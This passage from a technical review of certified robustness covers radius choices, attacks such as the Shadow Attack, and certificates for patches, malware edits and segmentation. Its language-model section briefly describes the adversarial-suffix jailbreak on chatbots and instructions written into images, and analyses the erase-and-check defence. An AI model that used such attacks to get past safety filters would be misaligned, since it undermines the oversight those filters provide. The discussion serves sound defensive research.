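where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training images, and E the loss that remains however large both become. The other letters are constants that they estimated, partly from the quality of the synthetic images. The fit predicts that accuracy under attack will level off near 90%, and that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. Their best network needed more than 10²¹. A certified network of the same kind can't score higher than it does under attack, so certified accuracy could reach that level only with better training methods or architectures. The forecast comes from one family of networks and one training recipe, and a new design could change it.

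### What holds back each series

For ReLU networks at 8/255, the evidence suggests that the method keeps certified accuracy low. SortNet scores four to five points higher on the same real images, and adversarial training gives the same seven-layer network better accuracy under attack. Better verifiers can add only about a point, so further gains depend on training that gives up less accuracy to keep interval bounds narrow. De Palma suggests that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations at this radius, but no theorem yet proves this.

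At 2/255, scores are still rising slowly. The method still reduces accuracy, but by less, and better verifiers could certify more of the images that survive attack but lack a certificate. The record is close to Zhang and Sun's ceiling, but this is weak evidence that the data allow no further gains. On downscaled ImageNet, network size is a more likely limit, since even the adversarially trained teacher classifies only 40.30% of unperturbed images correctly.

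Data is the main constraint for 1-Lipschitz networks on CIFAR-10 at ℓ2 radius 36/255, where generated images have raised certified accuracy more than new layers have. The lack of progress at 108/255 on real images has more to do with training objectives, which researchers have chosen to favor clean accuracy and small radii. On ImageNet, LipNeXt's scores were still rising with width at a billion parameters.

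Smoothing scores under ℓ2 levelled off because of the base classifiers, and rose again on ImageNet once researchers had better ones. At large ℓ2 radii, the method is also limited because the noise required for a certificate hides much of the image. Under ℓ∞, the factor of √d makes that limit much tighter, and using more votes or a better confidence bound helps little.

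## How large the certified perturbations are

At ℓ∞ radius 2/255, a colour value of 120 can become anything from 118 to 122. At 8/255 the range is 112 to 128, and the change may show as faint grain in a smooth area such as the sky. An ℓ2 radius is harder to picture, because the attacker decides how to divide it among the colour values.

### Spreading or concentrating an ℓ2 budget

An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of r who changes k colour values equally can change each by up to 255·r/√k brightness steps. The table gives this number for the whole image, a square of 10 by 10 pixels (300 colour values), and a single pixel (three colour values).

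| Images | ℓ2 radius | Whole image | 10×10 square | One pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 0.65 | 2.1 | 21 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 1.2 | 3.7 | 37 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 4.6 | 15 | 147 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.0 | 9.2 | 29 | 255 (full range) |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 0.66 | 15 | 147 |
| ImageNet | 2.0 | 1.3 | 29 | 255 (full range) |

Cohen and colleagues give a similar illustration for radius 1.0, which allows one value to change by 255 steps, ten values by 80 each, a hundred by 25 each, or a thousand by 8 each. Turning one black pixel white in all three colours requires a radius of 1.73.

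Ordinary image files store only whole steps, so they cannot record a uniform change of 0.65 steps. Within a radius of 36/255, an edit to a CIFAR-10 file can change at most 1,296 of its 3,072 values, each by one step. At radius 1.0 on ImageNet, the limit is 65,025 of about 150,000 values. In both cases, more than half of the values must stay unchanged.

### Converting between norms and resolutions

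The conversion from ℓ2 to ℓ∞ has a factor of √d because the ℓ∞ ball is a cube whose corners lie at an ℓ2 distance of ε√d from the centre. On CIFAR-10, √d is 55.4, so an ℓ2 ball needs a radius of 0.435 to contain the ℓ∞ ball of radius 2/255. On full-size ImageNet, even an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of 1.52.

*Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (2021) collects CIFAR-10 smoothing scores converted in this way. They are 62.6% at 2/255 and 25.2% at 8/255. At 16/255, smoothing certified only 10%, no better than a classifier that always gives the same answer.

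Converting an ℓ2 guarantee to ℓ∞ loses much of it. An ℓ2 ball of radius 0.435 covers a change of 111 steps to a single colour value, but the largest ℓ∞ cube inside it allows each value to change by only 2. Converting from ℓ∞ to ℓ2 loses just as much. The largest ℓ2 ball inside an ℓ∞ cube of 8/255 has a radius of 8/255, less than a quarter of the smallest ℓ2 radius in the CIFAR-10 tables. Converting a certificate to the other norm and back shrinks its radius by a factor of 55 on CIFAR-10 and 388 on ImageNet. A high score in one norm therefore implies little about robustness in the other.

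Resolution causes a similar problem within the ℓ2 norm. If a CIFAR-10 image is enlarged to 224 by 224 pixels, each pixel becomes a 7 by 7 block. Any perturbation is then repeated 49 times, so its ℓ2 norm is seven times as large, although the picture looks the same. A radius of 36/255 on the small image becomes 0.99 on the large one, close to the radius of 1.0 commonly used on ImageNet.

At a nominal radius of 1.0, the leading smoothing score in the public tables is 67% on ImageNet and 40% on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet score is higher despite a hundred times as many classes, but the CIFAR-10 perturbation is seven times as large per colour value. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed ℓ2 radius might seem "less impressive" on a larger image, but answer that larger images tolerate more noise and so allow larger certified radii. That is a good reason to raise the radius with the resolution,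 but a comparison at a fixed radius does not do this.

Even with the same norm and resolution, scores at different radii are hard to compare. A network with 36% certified accuracy at 8/255 may offer stronger protection than one with 65% at 2/255. Comparing them properly requires both networks' certified accuracy over a range of radii.

### Where the customary radii came from

The ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 became standard through research on attacks. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues used it for CIFAR-10 in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), which established adversarial training as the usual defense. They wanted the allowed changes to capture "perceptual similarity between images" and adopted the ℓ∞ ball as a natural choice that others had studied, but they also called for better notions of similarity. The paper doesn't derive the number 8 from a particular attack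 or from an experiment on what people can see.

*Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (Wong, Metzen and colleagues, 2018) described a perturbation of 8/255 as typical of empirical work. It reported certified results at that radius and at 2/255, where its proofs covered far more images. Both radii have remained in tables of certified accuracy since.

The ℓ2 radius of 36/255 has a stranger origin. Wong and colleagues wanted an ℓ2 ball with about the same volume as the ℓ∞ cube they were already using, and they converted the radius with

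ε₂ = √(d/π) · ε∞.

For MNIST, with 784 pixels and ε∞ = 0.1, the formula gives 1.58, the value they used. For CIFAR-10, with ε∞ = 2/255, they give 36/255, which matches the formula only if d is 1,024, the number of pixels. Counting all three colour channels makes d 3,072, and the formula then gives 62.5/255. The usual radius for 1-Lipschitz networks therefore seems to come from leaving out the colour channels.

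The formula is also approximate, as Wong and colleagues note. An exact calculation with 3,072 values gives about 54/255. Even with equal volumes, the two threat models would not be equivalent. A random point in the ℓ∞ cube usually lies about 64/255 from the centre, outside the ℓ2 ball of the same volume, and the corners are 111/255 away.

The other common radii for 1-Lipschitz networks, 72/255 and 108/255, are multiples of 36/255. Cohen and colleagues used round values for ImageNet, from 0.5 to 3.

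These values have probably lasted because a new score is hard to interpret without older ones at the same radius. Hu and colleagues still used the customary radii for LipNeXt in 2026. Fixed radii let readers compare scores across eight years. But the choice of 36/255 never depended on what an attacker could do, so a high score at that radius has no special meaning for security.

### How far apart the classes are

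One way to judge a radius is to compare it with the distance between images of different classes. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image with another label. The table gives the smallest distances they found, converted to brightness steps. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet covers a subset of ImageNet's classes.

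| Dataset | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training | Usual radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 188 | 207 | 25.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 54 | 56 | 8 |
| SVHN | 24 | 28 | 8 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 46 | 57 | 1.3 |

There were a few exceptions. Yang and his co-authors removed three of SVHN's 73,257 training images because one picture appeared twice with different labels and another was extremely noisy. Restricted ImageNet had three pairs of duplicates and two very noisy images.

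Any two CIFAR-10 training images with different labels differ by at least 54/255 in at least one colour value. The ℓ∞ balls around them therefore cannot overlap until the radius reaches 27/255, more than three times the largest radius in the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ tables.

Yang and colleagues also prove that such a gap makes perfect robust accuracy possible. Suppose that any two images of different classes are at least 2r apart, and let a classifier pick the class with the nearest member. An unperturbed image is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from every other. A perturbation of size r can change each distance by at most r, so the image's own class stays at least as close as any other. (An exact tie is possible only at the very edge of the ball.)

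The ceiling that Zhang and Sun estimated for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 requires the perturbed classes to overlap, so the measured gap is further evidence against it. Yang and colleagues cite separate work using optimal transport, a method for comparing distributions, which also found that typical perturbation sizes impose no minimum error on the standard datasets. Classes could still overlap among images outside the datasets, such as a photograph of a dog that could pass for a cat, but Yang and colleagues argue that the datasets mostly don't contain such images.

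The theorem also assumes that the classifier has access to every possible member of each class. A real classifier has only training examples, and a new image may be closer to an example of the wrong class than to any example of its own class. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) calls this misalignment and points out that it can happen even when the classes are well separated. Class separation therefore shows that the standard radii are modest for these datasets, but not how to learn a robust classifier from 50,000 images.

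### Ordinary changes that exceed the radii

Many changes that people hardly notice are larger than any certified radius. Suppose a photograph contains one vertical edge from top to bottom, where brightness differs by 100 steps between the two sides. Moving the picture sideways by one pixel changes the values along that edge by 100 steps, more than twelve times the ℓ∞ limit of 8. The ℓ2 size of the change is 3.8 on CIFAR-10 and 10.2 on full-size ImageNet. It is usually larger for real photographs because they have many edges.

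*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) uses the same one-pixel shift to argue that the usual limits are hard to connect with what real attackers can do. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017) makes a similar point about small rotations.

JPEG compression can also change an image by more than the certified radii. Suppose it changes the colour values by a root mean square of 3 steps, which few viewers would notice. The ℓ2 size of the change is then 0.65 on a CIFAR-10 image and 4.6 on an ImageNet one. The ImageNet figure is larger than every ImageNet radius that Cohen and colleagues reported. Near sharp edges, single values can easily change by more than 8 steps. A classifier may still label the compressed or shifted picture correctly, but the certificate for the original does not guarantee this.

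A different norm would not solve the problem. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) reports an experiment in which people judged when an altered image became just noticeably different. None of the pixel norms tested matched their judgements well, and neither did several more elaborate measures. The 3-norm, which adds up the cubes of the changes, came closest, but its fit still varied considerably.

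### Changing the picture inside the certified ball

Yang and colleagues measured distances between images in a dataset, but an attacker can build a new image that is much closer to the original and shows something else. If such an image lies inside the certified ball, the certificate guarantees that the classifier gets it wrong.

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) built what they call invariance-based adversarial examples from MNIST digits. In such examples, people see a new digit while the classifier's answer stays the same. For each test digit, a program searched the training set for the closest image of another digit, after trying small rotations and shifts, and then altered the test digit to resemble that image, using the whole ℓ∞ budget. It made 100 images at each radius, 0.3 and 0.4. One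 member of the team also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the ℓ∞ limit.

Forty people then classified the altered digits, mixed with an equal number of originals. An attack succeeded if at least 70% of them agreed on the same new digit:

| ℓ∞ radius | Made by the program | Made by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

The originals caused no such confusion. All evaluators agreed on 98 of 100 unaltered digits, and more than 90% agreed on the other two.

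Tramèr and colleagues then tested a network with a certified accuracy of 87% at radius 0.4. It gave the original label to 96% of the program's images for that radius, which is consistent with its certificates. But its labels matched the human labels on only 63% of these images (the paper's introduction gives 60%) and on 12% of those made by hand. The network's label almost never changed, so it was wrong on nearly every image where the human label had changed.

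With only 50 handmade images, the 12% has a standard error of almost five points, but the gap between 12% and 87% is far too large to be due to chance. The proof was correct, but it showed that the label would not change in cases where it should have changed.

An undefended network's labels matched people's labels on 51% of the program's successful images at 0.4, compared with 16% for a network adversarially trained at 0.3. Training against larger perturbations lowered the agreement further. Adding small rotations and shifts to the training images helped, but at large radii the robust networks still did worse than the undefended one.

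Tramèr and colleagues explain why the ordinary test set doesn't expose this weakness. MNIST digits are centred and clean, so a network can rely on features that predict the label within the dataset but don't define the digit. For example, the number of pixels brighter than half the maximum is a fairly good clue to an 8 in MNIST, and it withstands perturbations of 0.4. A network that relies on such clues can have high certified accuracy without recognizing digits as people do.

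The radius in this experiment was 0.4, or 102 brightness steps, which is about 13 times the 8/255 limit on CIFAR-10. But much smaller perturbations, if carefully chosen, can change what people see in colour images. Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work in which a change of 16/255 made a cat look like a print on a shower curtain, and a change of 25/255 reliably fooled people labelling CIFAR-10 images.

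Perturbations of 8/255 can already change an image's content, as in some attacked CIFAR-10 images that Bartoldson and colleagues judged invalid. They also cite a finding that attacked images fool people more easily when the attacked network is robust, so attacks on more robust networks may produce more invalid images during testing. At 2/255 there is much less room to change the content, and invalid images are probably rare.

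### What a larger radius would add

On CIFAR-10, increasing the certified radius from 2/255 to 8/255 covers many more attacks, and most images keep their meaning under any perturbation within the larger radius. Increasing it well beyond 8/255 would be less useful, and by 25/255 some certificates would guarantee answers that people consider wrong.

Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 also cannot exceed 10% once the radius is slightly above 0.5. Mądry and colleagues point out that perturbations of that size can turn any image into a uniform grey. The ball around every image then contains the same grey picture, and a classifier can give that picture only one label.

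The ImageNet ℓ2 tables leave more room for larger radii, since a radius of 1.0 allows a change of only two-thirds of a step when spread evenly over every colour value. A radius of 12.2 would allow 8 steps on every colour value, but it would also allow an attacker to paint an object about 18 pixels square that differs from its background by 100 steps. A classifier certified at that radius would have to keep the same prediction under either change.

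At somewhat larger radii, an attacker can replace the main subject of a photograph. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple using an ℓ2 change of 19, and a hermit crab with a strawberry using a change of 22. They describe random noise of the same size as imperceptible. Shifting a detailed photograph by one pixel can easily produce a change this large. So no ℓ2 radius can cover all the harmless changes and exclude all the meaningful ones. Attacks that don't fit any norm ball need a different kind of guarantee.

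A perfect measure of distance would place images with the same label closer together than images with different labels. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing one is as hard as solving the classification task, because a program with such a measure could label any image by finding the nearest labeled example.

The right radius also differs from one image to the next. A dog that fills the frame stays recognizable under changes that would erase a distant bird. A single radius for the whole test set is too small for some images and too large for others, and raising it makes it too large for more of them.

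## Whether certificates for small pixel changes help against realistic threats

Certified accuracy assumes that an attacker receives a random test image and can change it only slightly. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer and colleagues argue that few real attackers work under that rule. They sort attacks by what the attacker has to preserve:

| What limits the attacker | Example |
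|---|---|
| Nobody may notice any change | None found |
| The content must survive | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match illegally |
| The input must not look suspicious | Passing a face-recognition camera while guards watch |
| The input must deliver something | Spam and malware |
| Nothing | Unlocking a stolen phone |

Only the first row resembles a small norm ball, and the search found no convincing example of a real product or service that fits it. A pirate can crop the picture or film a television screen, because viewers will put up with the result. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works from every angle. A subtle change may escape detection for longer, but the attacker can usually succeed without one.

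### What attackers have been seen to do

Gilmer and colleagues call their examples sketches. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) looked for evidence in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm from AI, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples.

Apruzzese and colleagues then obtained data from a security company's phishing detector, which uses deep learning to recognize fraudulent websites. In July 2022 alone, the detector gave uncertain results for some 9,000 phishing pages, most of which were unlike anything in its training data. The researchers published screenshots of 100 evasive pages, and the tricks they found in those they examined closely had been known for decades.

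A 2021 contest in evading phishing detectors had similar results. The winning team needed 320 queries to the detector and the third-placed team needed 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing.

This evidence has gaps. The database can't include attacks that nobody noticed, and a victim rarely learns how an attacker found a harmful input. The phishing sample contains only pages the detector was uncertain about, so it leaves out the most successful attacks, such as a page optimized until the detector confidently accepted it. Apruzzese and colleagues ask whether real attackers compute gradients and answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)". *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on detecting network intrusions, still cites their work to support the statement that concrete evidence is lacking.

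Whether attackers use gradients doesn't determine whether they stay inside a norm ball. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker could try random changes and keep the best one. A certificate covers every change within its radius, however the attacker found it. The phishing pages are evidence against the usefulness of small radii mainly because they differed so much from the training data.

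### Attacks that change nothing

The simplest attack in Gilmer and colleagues' paper is the "test set attack", in which the attacker submits ordinary inputs and waits for a mistake. A defense that lowers clean accuracy makes this attack easier.

Whether certified training helps depends on how often inputs are attacked, as the seven-layer CIFAR-10 networks in CTBench illustrate. Suppose attacks within ℓ∞ radius 8/255 always fool the ordinary network, which has 91.27% clean accuracy. The MTL-IBP network, with 54.28% clean and 35.41% certified accuracy, is then guaranteed to classify more inputs correctly only if more than about 51% of them are attacks. Under the same assumption at 2/255, where MTL-IBP has 78.82% clean and 64.41% certified accuracy, the threshold is about 16%.

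EDAC, an adversarial training method, beats the certified MTL-IBP network in both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack at both radii. Even if every input were an attack, the certified network would be more accurate at 8/255 only if a future attack reduced EDAC's accuracy from 42.48% to below 35.41%. The certificate protects against that possibility, but the certified network's clean accuracy at this radius is almost 25 points lower than EDAC's.

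Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, disagrees with his co-authors about how much test errors matter. He argues that, for security, the frequency of errors matters less than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and reuse them against other models. A network with many scattered errors could then be safer than one with a few predictable ones. This argument is reasonable when an attacker needs one particular image misclassified, but it is weaker for a spammer who can send thousands of different images and needs only some of them to get through.

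### Large changes that earn a certificate

An attacker who changes an image by more than the certificate covers can make the classifier give a wrong label together with a large certified radius. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) did this in *Breaking certified defenses* with their Shadow Attack, whose changes can look like soft shadows or patches of light.

An ordinary attack sets a maximum size for the change δ. The Shadow Attack drops that limit and instead picks a wrong class and minimizes

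L(x + δ) + λ₁C(δ) + λ₂TV(δ) + λ₃D(δ).

L is low when the classifier assigns the altered image to the wrong class. C penalizes a large average change in any colour channel, TV penalizes differences between neighbouring pixels, and D penalizes changes that differ between red, green and blue. The weights λ set the balance between these terms. A smooth change in brightness over half the image has low penalties but a large ℓ2 norm.

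Against randomized smoothing, L is the average loss over 400 noisy copies of the altered image. Minimizing it pushes nearly all the votes towards the wrong class, which is exactly what produces a large radius. The table gives mean certified radii for natural images and attacked ones:

| Dataset | Noise level σ | Natural images | Shadow Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
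| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

Among images on which the classifier did not abstain, the attack succeeded on all of them when it could change the three colour channels separately, and on 98.5% when it had to change them equally. Ghiasi and colleagues write that the false certificates have larger radii on average than the natural ones. This is true for CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet the false radii are much smaller at the two higher noise levels. To save computation, the researchers tried only ten wrong classes per ImageNet image, so a full search might have found larger radii.

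The certificates were all mathematically valid. If the original image has a certified radius R for the right label and the altered image has a certified radius R′ for a wrong one, the balls of those radii around the two images cannot overlap, so the change must measure at least R + R′. For the average CIFAR-10 radii at σ = 0.5, this minimum is 0.47 + 0.65 = 1.12. The attack shows that a large radius is not evidence that the label is right, and that people may overlook changes far bigger than the radius.

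### What a certificate shows about a received image

A certified prediction is stable under small pixel changes, but it may still be wrong, and the image may already have been altered. Cullen, Montague and colleagues stress this limit in *Position*, and the Shadow Attack exploits it.

*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) gives a partial answer. It considers a system that answers only when it can certify a radius of ε around the image it receives. If an attacker has changed the image by at most ε, the original lies within that radius, so the model gives both images the same label. The attack therefore can't have changed the label in any answer the system gives.

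The two positions are compatible. The check guarantees that any alteration within ε did not change the answer, though it cannot detect whether someone altered the image. It doesn't correct a label that was already wrong, and it doesn't protect against the Shadow Attack, whose changes are larger than ε.

The check also lets attackers cause refusals, as Mangal and colleagues acknowledge. On a 1-Lipschitz network, a change of size ε can shrink the certified radius by up to ε, so a correct answer is guaranteed only if the original image had a radius of at least 2ε. The 256-million-parameter LipNeXt trained on real CIFAR-10 images certifies 73.2% of them at 36/255 but 58.8% at 72/255. With the check set to 36/255, an attacker might therefore block the answer on up to 14.4% of all the images, even though these count towards the network's certified accuracy at that radius.

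Cullen and colleagues also warn, drawing on their earlier work, that certificates can help attackers. An attacker who knows that the label cannot change within distance R can jump straight to that distance, read the next certificate and repeat. They recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

That advice makes sense against outsiders who lack the network's weights, but the usual threat model assumes the attacker has them, and anyone who does can compute the certificates. A search guided by certificates must still leave the certified ball to succeed, so it makes attacks beyond the radius easier without weakening the guarantee inside it.

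More broadly, they worry about "security theater", where users who hear that a model has a robustness guarantee may neglect other protections. They accept that any improvement still helps, but think the word "guarantee" is likely to mislead people who don't know its limits. They support this with an analogy to privacy guarantees, not a study of people who use certified models, so the risk is plausible but not demonstrated.

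### The case for norm balls

Mangal and colleagues accept that the ℓp threat model, which allows an attacker any change to an image within a fixed ℓp distance, is too weak because real attackers aren't held to that limit, and too strong because few of them control every pixel. They defend robustness under this model as a minimal requirement, because a classifier that changes its answer after an invisible change to the pixels is relying on something people would not consider relevant to the picture.

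Robustness to small pixel changes is necessary for broad guarantees, but some specific threats don't require it. Any set of harmless changes that includes all the invisible ones contains a small norm ball, so a classifier that fails inside the ball cannot be robust to the whole set. But someone who sticks a printed patch on an object can't adjust the rest of the picture, and a classifier could resist all such patches while failing under faint changes to the whole image.

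They also argue that nobody can define "looks the same to a person" in a form that allows proofs. A second neural network could judge similarity, but an attacker might fool both networks at once. A norm ball describes similarity poorly, but it is precise enough for a theorem.

A third argument is that robustness inside the ball carries over to other changes. Mangal and colleagues cite work that found such gains, but Gilmer and colleagues found a case with none. They tested the leading adversarially trained MNIST network of the time, which had withstood many attacks at ℓ∞ radius 0.3. When they altered only pixels more than two steps away from the digit's bright strokes, the digit stayed readable, but the network's accuracy fell to zero. Drawing a straight line across the image at a random angle also caused errors, after a median of six attempts.

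That network had no certificate, but a certificate would not have covered the background changes either. They were so large that a ball big enough to include them would also have included images of other digits.

### Blur, noise and brightness

Mao and colleagues tested how well networks with certified training handle corruptions that no attacker has chosen. They used MNIST-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption to handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10-C, a similar dataset of corrupted CIFAR-10 images. No network was trained on these corruptions.

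Certified and adversarial training both helped with blur, noise and pixelation. Both did worse than ordinary training when the brightness or contrast of the whole image changed. On MNIST-C, certified training did better than adversarial training on images reduced to their edges, but worse on images with a stripe across them.

Mao and colleagues attribute the pattern to how far each change moves an image from the original. Blur and noise leave the image fairly close, while a change in brightness moves every pixel in the same direction and takes the image far outside the ball. They suggest that more varied training images might help with brightness but could lower certified accuracy.

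The measure is accuracy on corrupted images divided by clean accuracy, which favors networks with low clean accuracy. A network with a better ratio may therefore classify fewer corrupted images correctly. On CIFAR-10, for example, even if a corruption didn't lower the accuracy of the MTL-IBP network trained for 8/255, the ordinary network would still classify more corrupted images correctly as long as it kept 60% of its clean accuracy.

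Neither the training radius nor the ranking by certified accuracy was closely related to the results. A method's certified accuracy rank is therefore a poor guide to how well it handles ordinary image damage, even where certified training as a whole helps.

### Guarantees for rotations and patches

Rotating a 224-by-224 photograph by one degree moves its corners by almost three pixels. In a detailed picture, this changes the pixel values by far more than any certified radius, even though the attacker chooses only the angle. Mangal and colleagues point to methods that bound parameters such as the angle instead of the pixel changes.

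Randomized smoothing can certify robustness to rotation by adding noise to the angle. If the noise has a standard deviation of 10 degrees and the leading class gets 99% of the votes, the usual formula gives a radius of about 23 degrees. There is no factor of √d, because the attacker can vary only one dimension, the angle. However, a computer has to estimate new pixel values after each rotation, so rotating twice is not quite the same as rotating once by the sum of the angles. A valid proof has to allow for the difference.

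Patches require a different method because they can make large changes to a small part of an image. A printed sticker that covers 32 by 32 pixels and changes each colour value by 128 steps has an ℓ2 size of about 28, but leaves 98% of the photograph unchanged. One defense classifies many narrow vertical bands of the image separately and takes a vote. Suppose there are 224 overlapping bands, one starting at each column and each 19 pixels wide. A sticker 32 pixels wide can touch at most 32 + 19 − 1 = 50 of them. Each touched band can move one vote from the leading class to the runner-up, so a lead of more than 100 votes is safe wherever the sticker goes and whatever is printed on it. Salman and colleagues (2022) built patch certificates of this general kind with vision transformers.

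Both methods reuse the idea of a stable vote, but a user can't conclude anything definite about either from a high score for small pixel changes. Each needs its own test, with the largest angle or the size of the sticker in place of ε.

### Malware and other sequences

The natural unit of change for files and text is an edit, such as inserting, deleting or replacing one byte, because they have no pixel values to adjust. Cullen and colleagues cite Huang and colleagues (2023), who certify sequence classifiers against a limited number of edits.

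Smoothing can give such a guarantee by deleting each byte of the file with probability p, classifying what is left, and repeating this to collect votes. If an attacker changes r bytes, the shortened copies of the original and altered files are identical whenever all r of those bytes are deleted, which happens with probability pʳ. The leading class's share of the votes can therefore fall by at most 1 − pʳ.

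With p = 0.97 and a share of 99%, the class keeps its majority for up to 22 changed bytes. With p = 0.995 the limit rises to 134 bytes, but the classifier receives only one byte in 200. That may be enough for a large program, since thousands of bytes still remain.

The guarantee offers much less protection against the methods malware authors use. Gilmer and colleagues note that sophisticated authors already encrypt the harmful part of a program and vary the code that decrypts it. This can change most of the file, far more than 134 edits, without changing what the program does. An edit certificate is more useful against someone who patches a few bytes of an existing file.

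### Segmentation

Segmentation networks assign a class to each pixel, for example to separate road from pavement. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) applies 1-Lipschitz networks to this task. Its certificate gives the lowest share of correctly labelled pixels that an attack could leave.

Each pixel has its own radius, calculated from the gap between its top two scores. Since all the pixels' scores come from one 1-Lipschitz network, the attacker has a single budget, ε, for all of them, and can change several labels only if the squares of those pixels' radii add up to at most ε². In the worst case, the attacker changes the pixels with the smallest radii. If the four smallest radii are 0.03, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.07 and ε is 0.1, the first three squares add up to 0.0061 and the fourth brings the total to 0.011, which exceeds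 the limit of 0.01, so at most three labels can change.

They tested this on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, and compared it with a smoothing method called SegCertify:

| ℓ2 radius | Method | Certified pixel accuracy | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1-Lipschitz network | 81.80% | about 0.1 s |
| 0.1 | SegCertify, 80 passes | 83.13% | 62.1 s |
| 0.17 | 1-Lipschitz network | 77.34% | about 0.1 s |
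| 0.17 | SegCertify, 120 passes | 84.84% | 63.3 s |

These high accuracies are for radii that are tiny for images this large. Within a radius of 0.17, an attacker could change only 1,879 of the 3.1 million colour values by one brightness step each. Enlarging a CIFAR-10 image to this resolution multiplies the ℓ2 size of any change by 32, so the radius corresponds to about 0.005 on CIFAR-10, where 1-Lipschitz networks are usually tested at radii of at least 0.14. The speed of certification has carried over from classification much better than the size of the guarantee.

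Massena and colleagues also certified a network that outlines polyps, growths on the wall of the bowel, in endoscope images. The network is guaranteed to miss no more than 61.2% of the polyp pixels at radius 0.1, and no more than 87.1% at radius 0.3. Real attacks may do less damage than these bounds allow, but a surgeon could hardly rely on a guarantee that allows most of a polyp to go unmarked.

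### Language and multimodal models

The best-known attack on chatbots adds a string of gibberish to a harmful request, which gets the model to answer when it would otherwise refuse. Mangal and colleagues cite it as an attack that doesn't fit an ℓp ball. A certificate for text has to bound the number of changed or added tokens (the word fragments a language model reads).

Random deletion works poorly here because prompts are short. To certify against 20 added tokens with a vote share of 99%, the bound above requires deleting nearly 97% of the tokens. That would leave about three tokens of a 100-token request, and no classifier could judge the request from those.

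A narrower guarantee is possible for a filter that only has to recognize harmful requests. Kumar and colleagues proposed one called erase-and-check in 2023. In its simplest form, the filter checks the full prompt, then the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to 20. It blocks the prompt if it classifies any version as harmful. If an attacker has added up to 20 tokens to the end of a harmful request, one of the versions is the original request, so the filter still blocks the prompt if it classifies that request as harmful.

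The method requires 21 checks per prompt and raises more false alarms. A filter that wrongly blocks 1% of harmless texts could block up to 21% of harmless prompts when it runs 21 checks on each. The proof also covers only added text, so it doesn't apply when an attacker rewords the request or spreads it over several messages.

Models that accept pictures as well as text have a pixel input again, so a norm ball is at least well defined. Smoothing could certify the answer to a yes-or-no question about a picture, because it treats the model as a black box. But if each answer takes one second, 100,000 votes take 28 hours. Free text is harder to certify, because the votes have to fall into a small number of classes. An attacker can also write an instruction in the picture, and turning 500 white pixels black to form the letters is an ℓ2 change of almost 39.

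The architectures behind the deterministic scores do not transfer directly to language models either. Most language models use attention, in which each token's weight depends on the other tokens, and a standard attention layer has no finite Lipschitz constant. Massena and colleagues left attention out of their networks for this reason and note that only very recent work has begun to address the problem. Mangal and colleagues hope that transformers with tight Lipschitz bounds will eventually allow some guarantees for language models. Even then, a bound that covers only small changes to a token's internal representation would be hard to use, because replacing one word with another changes that representation by a large amount.

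### Use in working systems

Mangal and colleagues, who favor certification, wrote in 2023 that "certified defenses are not widely adopted" and that the practical impact of the research was unclear. In 2025, Cullen and colleagues described certification research projects as still at a low level of technology readiness. Massena is affiliated with the French railway company SNCF, which suggests some industrial interest, but the published tests use public datasets.

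Part of the reason may be that a classifier is rarely the only obstacle an attacker faces. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection, in which several layers combine machine learning with other techniques. The first layers stop attackers from sending masses of queries, and few events reach the deep learning model at the bottom. The system also delays its final decision, so attackers get little feedback. A certificate for the deep learning model would add protection only against attackers who had already passed the other layers, and the same money may be better spent on other defenses.

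Certificates could still be useful when there is no attacker. Mangal and colleagues cite work on camera-based control systems in which robustly trained models tended to be more accurate on inputs where they were locally robust. A system could treat a missing certificate as a reason to slow down or ask a person. This would need testing for each application, because a certificate does not guarantee that the correlation holds.

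The software would also have to become more reliable. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes three exploitable flaws in a published Lipschitz certifier by Leino and colleagues. Two were programming errors and the third came from floating-point arithmetic. One of the programming errors let a supplier who chose a network's initial weights make the certifier accept inputs that were not robust, even after the buyer had trained the network for robustness. The paper presents a replacement that has been proved correct by computer, which rules out all three flaws.
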